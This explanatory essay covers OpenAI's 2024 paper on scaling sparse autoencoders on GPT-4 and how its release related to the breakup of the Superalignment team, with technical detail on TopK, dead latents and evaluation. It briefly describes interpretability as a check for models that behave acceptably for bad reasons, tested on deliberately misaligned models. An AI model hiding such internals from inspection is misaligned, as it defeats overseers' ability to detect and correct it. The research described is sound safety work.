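# OpenAI's 2024 sparse-autoencoder paper and the end of its Superalignment team: what the release shows about support for safety research

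## The team, the computing pledge and the research method

OpenAI's Superalignment team existed from July 2023 to May 2024 and studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. On 6 June 2024, about three weeks after dissolving the team, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The paper came from the team's interpretability group, which tried to explain what happens inside neural networks. It presented a method for finding patterns that people can interpret inside GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most capable language models.

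### The team and its purpose

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) defines "alignment" as efforts to make AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. OpenAI's standard technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only if the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI argued that people would be unable to do this for systems much smarter than themselves, and that the technique would therefore fail where the danger was greatest. It thought such systems could arrive within the decade, and it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

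OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a human researcher, and then run it on vast amounts of computing. To trust such a system, OpenAI needed a training method in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It also needed checks on the result, which researchers would test by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. The checks included interpretability, because a model can give acceptable answers for bad reasons. OpenAI therefore proposed an automated search for "problematic internals" alongside the search for bad behaviour. Interpretability was part of the plan from the first day, but it was one of several lines of work, so a paper on it can show only part of what the team did.

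Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Leike said at the time that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). William Saunders, a former member, also recalls in *William_S's Shortform* an Alignment team that "eventually became the Superalignment team".

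OpenAI broke the team up in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. About 25 members remained, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* article based largely on anonymous sources. Those sources also said that Sutskever had not helped direct the team since late November 2023, when the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, left Sutskever estranged from the company. Other reports said he co-led the team remotely. If Kahn's sources are right, Leike ran the team alone for roughly its last six months.

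### The wording of the pledge

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it also promised compute, meaning computing capacity, here mainly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The promise appears twice in the announcement, in different words. In the summary at the top, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In the next sentence, it calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but adds that "we expect many teams to contribute".

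The summary of the pledge suggests that the new team would get the chips. The longer version assigns them to a problem, which other teams might also work on. In both versions, the 20% is a share of the fixed amount of compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and neither version gives a number of chips or a yearly schedule. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The promise grew vaguer as people repeated it. In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI, in a *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether it would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators cited the original announcement but left out the words "secured to date" and widened superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research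 over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that, "as we said last july", the company had committed the 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company"; NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces the post.

OpenAI had not quite said that. In the 2023 text, it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman. But it also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models, and a promise to "safety efforts across the entire company" would include that work too. The difference matters because Kahn's sources said that the team never received anything close to 20%, which would break the promise in the summary but not necessarily the one Altman described a year later.

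### Why activations are hard to read, and what a sparse autoencoder does

While a neural network processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can record every activation but cannot interpret them, because nobody designed the network part by part. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, explains that engineers design the procedure that trains a network, and that the resulting network has no obvious components.

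Most neurons, the units that each produce a single activation, do not stand for one concept. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that became active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks for a web page). A researcher therefore learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. The activity is also dense, meaning that nearly every neuron is active to some degree on every input, although any given passage involves only a small fraction of the concepts a model has learned.

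Working out a dish's ingredients from its nutrition label is much the same problem. The label lists total fat, sugar, salt and protein. No total belongs to a single ingredient, since butter, nuts and cheese all add to the fat, and almost every dish contains some of almost every nutrient listed. Yet each dish contains only a handful of the thousands of ingredients a shop sells. Someone with the labels of millions of dishes but no recipes could try drawing up a long list of possible ingredients, each with its own amounts of fat, sugar, salt and protein, and revise it until a few of them, in the right amounts, added up to each label. They could test the list by comparing its totals with the printed ones.

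A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train separately on activations recorded from a larger one. Its first half takes in a set of activations and assigns an amount to every item, or latent, in a large dictionary. It is called sparse because nearly all these amounts are zero. Its second half adds up the few remaining latents to rebuild the activations. The gap between the rebuilt activations and the originals is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the whole dictionary to make this error small while keeping the number of active latents low. These aims conflict because having more latents active makes the activations easier to rebuild, but it also gives a person more to read, and each latent may mean less.

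An SAE is trained without being given a list of concepts to find. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the passages on which a latent is active and tries to say what they have in common. If the latent seems to match a concept that people recognise, researchers call it a feature. Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee recognisable features, because a latent can help to rebuild the activations without matching any concept people have a word for. Some latents also stop activating during training. These dead latents contribute nothing but still take up room in the dictionary, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow.

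A model as broad as GPT-4 has learned a huge number of concepts, so an SAE needs a huge dictionary to cover most of them. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and OpenAI thought that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions. Training at that scale uses a great deal of compute, so a promise of chips matters to this kind of research in particular.

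### The earlier interpretability work

OpenAI's researchers studied single neurons before they turned to SAEs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 9 May 2023, two months before the Superalignment team existed. The researchers used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored on how well the prediction matched the real activity. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. One possible reason was that many neurons represent several distinct concepts, which is the problem SAEs address.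 Six of the ten researchers were also among the 2024 paper's nine authors.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), published in October 2023, reported Anthropic's SAE results on a very small language model. Gao and colleagues later used that version of the method as their baseline. By March 2024 the Superalignment team had a working tool that used SAEs. *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024) described software for investigating why a small language model produced one word rather than another. Users could see which neurons, SAE latents and other components contributed to the choice, read automatically written explanations of them, and intervene in the model's processing to see what changed. So the June 2024 paper continued research that OpenAI had paid for since before the pledge, and its researchers were already using SAEs while the team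 still existed.

### Four kinds of support

"Support" is too loose a word for the question about the June release, because a company can back a piece of research in one way and starve it in another. Institutional support here means four separate things:

- Permission to publish: the company lets its researchers release their results, and perhaps their code and trained models as well. The decision comes late in a project, when most of the cost lies in the past, although a company may hesitate to hand useful methods to its competitors.
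- Staff: the company pays people to do the work, and leaves them enough time and freedom from other duties to finish it.
- Compute: the company gives the researchers the chips their experiments need. A team can have enough for the experiments it ran and far too little for the ones it wanted to run.
- Continuation: the company keeps the research going after a given paper, with people who have the time and the means to take the next step.

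In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. It was also hiring researchers and engineers, planned to share the results "broadly", and set a goal four years away. The team lasted less than eleven months, though its research might have continued elsewhere in the company. Axios reported that OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research.

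A published paper may well be better evidence of some kinds of support than of others. It is direct evidence of permission to publish. It also shows that researchers had the time and chips to run the experiments, but not what they asked for and did not get. It is even weaker evidence of continued support, because it records work already done, and a company can release the last results of a project it does not intend to resume.

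## From the resignations to the release: the dates

OpenAI released the sparse-autoencoder paper 20 days after it confirmed that it had dissolved the Superalignment team. What the release shows about OpenAI's support for safety research depends on how much of the work the researchers had done before that confirmation, and on what the company had to allow or pay for afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
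| 14 May 2024 | OpenAI announces that Sutskever is leaving; Leike posts that he has resigned |
| 16 May | Leike's last day |
| 17 May | Leike explains his resignation on X (formerly Twitter); OpenAI confirms that it has dissolved the team |
| 21 May | Anthropic publishes SAE results from one of its large models |
| 4 June | Current and former employees of AI companies publish an open letter |
| 6 June | OpenAI releases the SAE paper |
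| 27 June | OpenAI publishes a paper on critic models, with Leike among the authors |
| April 2025 | The researchers present the SAE paper at a conference |

### When the team ended

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on a Tuesday, in a post that named Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist. In his message to staff, which makes up most of the post, Altman praised both men and did not mention Leike or the Superalignment team. Leike wrote "I resigned" on X the same day, according to Fortune (2024). On Friday he gave his reasons, including a shortage of compute, in a longer thread. That day OpenAI told Bloomberg it would not keep the group as a separate team. The resulting report, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), described the team as "effectively dissolved".

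Accounts conflict on when the dissolution began. OpenAI told Axios that the change had started "weeks ago". Kahn reported that, after Leike resigned, the company told the remaining staff it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within OpenAI. He puts the resignation on the Friday, "two days after Sutskever's departure", but Leike had posted it on the Tuesday, so Kahn probably mistook the thread for the resignation. Staff may therefore have heard the news anytime between the Tuesday evening and the Friday.

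Both accounts could be true. Managers may have begun moving people or projects in April or early May and told the whole team only after its leaders had left. But OpenAI gave its version just as Leike's criticism became public, when it had an obvious interest in presenting the dissolution as a planned reorganisation, and Axios' report contains no detail to support it. An early LessWrong forum post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, also counts against OpenAI's version. It said that John Schulman, another of OpenAI's co-founders, would now lead Superalignment, "it seems". OpenAI would have had little reason to appoint a new head for a team it had been breaking up for weeks. The poster was plainly unsure, though, and Schulman may have been taking over the work without the team. Kahn's order of events seems more likely, but there is little evidence for either.

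Whether the reorganisation began in April or mid-May changes only how much of the work on the paper overlapped with it. If it began in mid-May, the researchers did nearly everything while the team was intact. If it began in April, they ran some of their experiments during it, and OpenAI kept the project going through more than 20 days of reorganisation.

### How much of the work came before

In his thread, after listing some of his team's past achievements, Leike wrote, "More exciting stuff is coming out soon." He did not say which work he meant, but the SAE paper fits, since he co-wrote it and it came out within three weeks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, published on 27 June, also fits. It describes a model that OpenAI researchers trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, which was part of the Superalignment plan to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.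 The release of two such papers within six weeks of the dissolution suggests that the team left behind a stock of nearly finished research.

Leike's remark also shows that he took it for granted the company's leaders would allow the work to be published, even though he was leaving in open disagreement with them.

The paper's acknowledgments suggest that the project began even earlier. In them, the researchers thank William Saunders for an early tool for visualising autoencoder latents. Saunders says he resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, so he must have built the tool at least three months before the dissolution. He may have built it for the team's earlier SAE work, such as the SAEs in *Transformer Debugger*, rather than for this paper in particular.

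To reduce the number of dead latents, Gao and colleagues initialize the SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder. In a footnote, they write that "concurrent work" at Anthropic presents the same technique, citing *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes from April 2024. If "concurrent" is accurate, OpenAI's researchers had worked out this part of their method by about then.

The OpenAI researchers were still running experiments that spring. Their paper compares their SAE with a "gated" design from *Improving dictionary learning with gated sparse autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind researchers published in April. They also used changes to the training procedure from Anthropic's April notes when training the comparison SAEs on GPT-4. Unless they had advance knowledge of these ideas, they ran the comparisons between April and early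 June. The gated comparison on GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, covered three learning rates and five settings for sparsity. That makes 15 training runs if they tried every combination, each with six passes over 6.4 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words in which a language model processes text). Such runs need little compute because GPT-2 small is tiny by 2024 standards, but someone still had to set them up and read the results.

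In the main experiment, the researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. They don't report how long this took. In most of their experiments they processed 131,072 tokens per training step, and at that rate 40 billion tokens would take about 305,000 steps. Training would last three and a half days at one step per second, or almost 18 days at one step every five seconds. The run alone could just have fitted between 17 May and 6 June.

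The preparation for the main training run could not have fitted between the resignations and the release. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the researchers explained that they had first done "very extensive ablations at small scale", experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time. By the time they launched "the big run", they had already worked out how to adjust all the relevant settings for a larger SAE. They then had to evaluate the result, prepare the code and visualisations for release, and write the paper. This sequence of tasks, rather than the length of the run itself, makes it very unlikely that they launched the run after 17 May.

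They did cut the run short. In a caption, they write that they "did not have time" to train this SAE for as long as their scaling experiments called for, "due to compute constraints". The 2025 conference version has the same caption, so they apparently never finished the run for the paper. The caption doesn't specify the constraint. They may have lost access to chips when the team broke up, but the run may equally have hit an ordinary budget limit before May.

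### What continued after 17 May

Gao and colleagues were still working on the paper after the Superalignment team was disbanded. Their bibliography gives access dates of 21 May for two datasets and 24 May for an essay. These dates are the same in the June 2024 version and the conference version.

The two datasets, a collection of news articles and a set of texts generated by GPT-2, belong to a group of 61 tests of whether an SAE has a latent for a particular concept. An access date shows when someone looked up a page for a reference, not when anyone ran the test, which could have been months earlier. The essay, Gabriel Goh's *Decoding the thought vector* (2016), is cited in the paper's opening sentence as an example of earlier work, so someone was still adding to or checking the introduction a week after the dissolution. A conference deadline may explain the burst of activity on 21 May. Full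 papers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, were due on 22 May, though nothing in the paper shows that the researchers submitted it there.

Gao and colleagues also cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper of 21 May. They compare their own figure of 7% dead latents with Anthropic's SAE of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. They followed Anthropic's definition of a dead latent, and they drew on Anthropic's method when they searched a GPT-2 SAE for latents connected with safety, such as one for profanity. If they learned of that method only on publication, they did this search in the last two weeks before the release. But they thank four of the Anthropic paper's authors for discussions, and one of the four also for comments on a draft, so they may well have known about it sooner. The citation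 is therefore good evidence that they revised the text after 21 May, but weak evidence that they were still experimenting then.

In the acknowledgments of the paper's June 2024 version, the researchers thank Leike and Sutskever, then David Farhi "for supporting our work after their departure". They do not explain what this support involved, which might have been anything from protecting their time to approving the release, but it means that someone at OpenAI backed the project after its former leaders left.

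OpenAI kept paying researchers to finish the paper and let them publish it, though it could have moved them to other tasks at once or held the paper back. This was modest continued support for the research, because finishing a paper takes weeks, whereas the next step would have needed new experiments and more chips.

### What OpenAI released

On 6 June OpenAI published the paper with a blog post, the code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and an online viewer. The viewer shows passages of text that activate a chosen latent from GPT-2 small or GPT-4.

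OpenAI released more for GPT-2 small than for GPT-4. Anyone could download the GPT-2 SAEs, run them on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had made public years earlier, and check or extend the results. OpenAI did not release the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, though outsiders could have done little with it without access to GPT-4's activations. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogged about the release the same day, quoted a notice in the online viewer: "Only 65536 features available." According to the notice, the example passages came from a public collection of text, not OpenAI's internal training data, which suggests that it concerned GPT-4. If so, visitors could inspect about 0.4% of that SAE's latents.

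This is still substantial evidence that OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish. The paper describes the training method in enough detail for a competitor to use it, including how the researchers kept latents from becoming permanently inactive and how they split the work between chips. OpenAI withheld the parts that would have exposed its commercial model, as it did with GPT-4 in general.

In the blog post, OpenAI also said it hoped the features would prove useful for monitoring and steering language models, and that it planned "to test this in our frontier models". OpenAI did not mention the Superalignment team in the post, though that team had done the research and no longer existed. The paper names the team in a footnote on its first page.

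Gao and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at ICLR 2025, after the Superalignment team had ended. ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, reserves such talks for a small share of the papers it accepts. The paper still listed all nine authors, including Leike and Sutskever. Its selection reflects well on the research, but the reviewers made that decision, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's support beyond the staff time that the revisions and the talk required.

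### How people read the timing

The paper came out during a public argument about OpenAI and safety. In late May the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee with Altman among its leaders. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described the committee as a new team with the same charge as the one Altman had dismantled. That is misleading, because the committee's job was to advise the board on safety decisions, while the Superalignment team had done research.

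Two days before the release, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an end to agreements that forbid former employees to criticise them, an anonymous channel for reporting risks to boards and regulators, and protection from retaliation. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. The letter did not mention compute or interpretability, but three of the seven named signatories also appear in the acknowledgments of the SAE paper: Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Neel Nanda. Wainwright, formerly of OpenAI, had supplied the original idea and code for one of the paper's analyses.

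Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the letter in a pattern familiar from Meta and Google. A company hires idealistic people to work on safeguards, its executives lose interest, and some of the employees speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says the team's work is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's statement of 17 May about integrating the group across its research closely matches the last step. The paper's release three weeks later is only weak evidence against that reading, since the researchers had done most of the work by then.

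Commentators on the paper paid little attention to the team's dissolution. Willison noted that two of the nine authors were "high profile figures that left OpenAI within the past month", but drew no conclusion from it. He wrote more about the viewer, where he had found a latent that seemed to combine God's approval with telling a doctor about prescriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* explained the method and its limits without mentioning the departures. Both compared the release with Anthropic's.

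That comparison suggests OpenAI may have timed the release to answer a competitor that had published similar results 16 days earlier. It may also have wanted good news about safety after Leike's thread, or the paper may simply have been ready. The dates fit all three explanations equally well. The researchers were already polishing references in May, which counts against the idea that OpenAI produced the release in response to the open letter, though the company could still have chosen the release date for that reason.

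The researchers had their own reasons for publishing the paper. In the LessWrong discussion, the author who described the small-scale tests hoped it would give others "a recipe to push autoencoders really quickly", so the field would run into the method's limitations sooner.

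## What the paper did and found

Gao and colleagues found a way to train very large sparse autoencoders in which most latents stay in use, and they measured how much adding latents improves the reconstruction. They made less progress in showing that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. The training method and measurements indicate how much skilled work OpenAI paid for, but the limited progress on interpreting latents indicates how much work remained when the Superalignment team ended.

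### The baseline and its penalty

The researchers recorded activations from the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. They did this at one point in each model, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They chose a late layer because they expected to find many features there, but avoided the very last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token.

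Their baseline was the SAE design from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. Let x be the list of activations, z the list of amounts, one for each latent, and x̂ the reconstruction. The encoder and the decoder are then:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and b and c are adjustable offsets. Each row of E holds the pattern to which one latent responds. Each column of D holds the pattern that the latent adds to the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

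‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, a sum of squared differences. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the amounts multiplied by a constant, λ. Only the penalty keeps the SAE from using thousands of latents at once.

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly. They penalise the sum of the latents' amounts instead, which also falls when an active latent merely gets weaker. Suppose a latent would contribute best to the reconstruction at the amount a. With the penalty, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's actual amount and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so every active latent ends up too weak by λ/2, at least when the latents' patterns do not overlap. Several research groups were trying to fix this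 shrinkage in 2024.

The penalty is also awkward to use because researchers cannot directly set the number of active latents, for example to 128. They have to try several values of λ, see how many latents each one leaves active, and repeat this whenever the dictionary size changes.

### TopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and limited the number of active latents directly. Their encoder calculates a score for every latent, and a function called TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

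z = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder stays the same, and the loss is now just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed autoencoders of this kind in 2013. The paper's contribution was making them work for language models with dictionaries of millions of latents.

A toy SAE with four latents and k = 2 shows the difference. Take the activations (3.4, 1, 3.7), ignore the offsets, and suppose that the encoder produces these scores:

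| Latent | Pattern it adds, per unit | Score | Amount after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |

The decoder adds one unit of latent 2 to five units of latent 4 and gets (3, 1, 4). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, the smallest possible with these two latents. With an L1 penalty and λ = 1, the best amounts would be 0.5 and 4.5, giving a reconstruction of (2.7, 0.5, 3.6) and a squared error of 0.75. Training would still arrive at these amounts because they lower the total loss, including the penalty, from 6.25 to 5.75.

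The researchers looked for the same effect in real SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the amounts that gave the lowest error. For the baseline SAEs, the best amounts were on average larger than the ones the encoder had produced. The TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the amounts closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK SAEs must also have had better dictionaries or a better choice of latents.

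With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error than the baseline at the same sparsity and was about level with Google DeepMind's gated design, which also avoids shrinkage. Its lead over the baseline grew as the dictionary got larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested TopK and other designs on artificial data, where the true features are known. In their more realistic setting, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while three other designs recovered 7–9%.

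TopK has drawbacks of its own. It gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or the key word of a legal argument, and the researchers thought this was probably not ideal. An SAE trained with one value of k also did badly when run with a much larger one. The researchers could fix this by adding a second loss for 4k latents, but that slightly reduced accuracy at k itself. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers recommended training a separate SAE for each k instead.

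### Keeping latents alive

Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Dead latents tend to stay dead because the reconstruction error provides no training signal for a latent that never ranks among the top k. In an SAE with 2 million latents for GPT-2 small, up to 90% of the latents died when the researchers did nothing to prevent it, leaving as few as about 200,000 working latents.

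The researchers' first remedy was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's row in E begins as a copy of its column in D. Latent 4 in the toy case would start out responding to the same pattern it adds, (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the two patterns were unrelated, the latent would at first add something that had little to do with what triggered it, and training might lower its score until it stopped activating. That is a likely reason the remedy works, though the researchers do not state one. Training can later change the two patterns independently.

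The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, similar to an earlier technique called "ghost grads". It sets the dead latents to work on whatever the live ones have missed. The SAE first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. It then builds an estimate of that error, ê, from the highest-scoring dead latents alone, usually 512 of them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

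with α usually set to 1/32, so that the main reconstruction still dominates. In the toy case, the error is (0.4, 0, −0.3). If latent 1 were dead, the auxiliary loss would push its pattern towards (0.8, 0, −0.6), half a unit of which would fill the gap exactly. Once the latent adds something useful, it has a chance of ranking among the top k again. The extra loss raised the cost of training by only about 10%.

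With both remedies, 7% of the latents in the SAE for GPT-4 were still dead. That was more than a million latents, but nearly 15 million stayed in use. The 90% and 7% figures are not a before-and-after comparison, because they come from SAEs of different sizes for different language models. The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence for the remedies. In that experiment, the number of dead latents jumped early in training, then generally fell if the researchers had used either remedy or both. Their baseline SAEs also had few dead latents, because the researchers used an older technique of restarting dead latents several times during training, so the new remedies were not the only workable ones.

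Other researchers have since had similar success with the auxiliary loss. *Explanations that Transfer*, a 2026 paper on medical search, used it to reduce the share of dead latents in a much smaller SAE from about 29% to 0.4%.

Training at this size also took a lot of software engineering. Only k latents are active on each token, so most multiplications in ordinary code would involve zeros. The researchers wrote routines that skip them, which in theory reduces computation by up to a factor of six. They report that a naive version could be ten times slower at the largest sizes. One of them wrote on LessWrong that scaling up SAEs was a big part of the paper's contribution. This work takes experienced engineers a good deal of time, so it is evidence that OpenAI supported the project with staff.

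### How the error falls as the dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4's activations, varying the number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k. They then fitted one formula to the results. It predicts the normalised mean squared error, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. A value of 1 is no better than that guess, and 0 is perfect. With their constants filled in and ln standing for the natural logarithm, the formula is:

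L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second part does not contain n at all, so it is a floor that no number of extra latents can lower. For two dictionary sizes and two values of k, the formula gives these errors:

| | n = 131,072 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| k = 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

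At k = 128, a dictionary eight times as large lowers the error from about 0.34 to 0.28, or about a sixth. The floor accounts for 0.18 of both figures, so the part that can still shrink falls from 0.16 to 0.10, more than a third. This part falls faster when k is larger. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper, reports the same tendency in SAEs for a different kind of data, numerical summaries of scientific abstracts.

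The improvement is regular but takes much more computing. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, so a dictionary eight times as large needs nearly four times as many tokens. Each token also takes about eight times as much computing to process, so lowering the error by one-sixth takes about thirty times the computing in total. Because the improvement is regular, researchers can use small SAEs to estimate the gain before deciding whether to train a large one. At a fixed k, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

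The floor on reconstruction error surprised the researchers, because a large enough SAE should be able to reconstruct anything. They suspected that some of a language model's internal activity has little structure for an SAE to capture. To test this, they trained SAEs on random noise. The error fell as the SAEs grew, but with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. The apparent floor may therefore be a part of the error that falls too slowly to notice.

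A lower error also does not mean that the SAE has found proportionally more concepts. Some concepts may vary continuously, and an SAE can reduce its error by using many latents for fine divisions of one common concept while missing rarer ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an extreme case in which 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, though they could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way. Gao and colleagues described an even more extreme case, in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and k = 1 would have no error but would teach us nothing, because it could store a separate latent for every possible pattern of activations.

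### Four tests of quality

For this reason the researchers tested their SAEs in four other ways. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four. Increasing k, the number of active latents, improved results on two of the tests, up to a point, but made simple explanations less accurate.

#### Running GPT-4 on the reconstruction

In the first test, the researchers replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction as the model ran, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. This matters because a small reconstruction error can still remove something the model's behaviour depends on.

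Earlier papers had compared the damage with the effect of setting all the activations to zero, and on that scale the 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks a language model, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's prediction loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 with the activations at zero. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%, but a difference of 0.18 can separate a strong language model from a much weaker one.

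Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did when running on the SAE's reconstruction. The answer was 10% of the compute used for GPT-4's main training. By this measure, the SAE loses a good deal of what distinguishes GPT-4 from a lesser model, and some of what it loses may be what safety researchers would want to examine. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the figure as grounds for concern about the accuracy of SAEs in general. The comparison covers only average prediction, so it does not show which abilities suffered. The SAE had also not finished training because of limited compute, and a longer run would probably have narrowed the gap.

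#### Looking for known concepts

The second test used 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a text is in German, whether a person is a politician, or whether a news article is about sport. For each task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each latent's score alone and kept the best result. They then averaged these results over the tasks. If an SAE has a latent for German, that latent alone should identify the German texts.

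The result is a loss, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would give 0.693. The best individual dimensions of GPT-4's residual stream reached 0.600. The SAEs for GPT-4 beat this and kept improving during training, even though their training did not use the tasks. In the largest SAE, latents that did well on the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

This is good evidence that some latents match familiar concepts, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the concepts, and they acknowledge that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also used each latent's score from before TopK removes the low scores, so a latent could do well even on texts where the SAE would not have used it.

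#### Explaining latents with short phrases

The third test measured whether a simple rule could predict when a latent activates. People can easily mistake a poor rule for a good one. In the team's earlier work on neurons, one neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well because it had high recall, meaning that it caught most of the places where the neuron was active. But it had low precision, because it also predicted activity in many places where the neuron was inactive.

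Checking precision with explanations written by GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph. It starts from passages that activate a latent and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it. It then tests which of the remaining tokens matter and replaces the others with wildcards, producing a set of short phrases with gaps. On GPT-2 small, these phrases had more than 1.5 times the recall for TopK latents as for the baseline's latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision.

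The researchers then ran GPT-2 small using only the latent activations that these rules predicted. In the best case, GPT-2 small predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it. That is a weak baseline, and the rules left most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained. But the rules are phrases with gaps, which cannot describe an abstract concept, so this may be due more to the rules than to the latents.

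#### Switching latents off

In the fourth test, the researchers switched off one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed over a stretch of 16 tokens. If a latent stands for one specific thing, removing it should change a few of these scores a lot and the rest very little.

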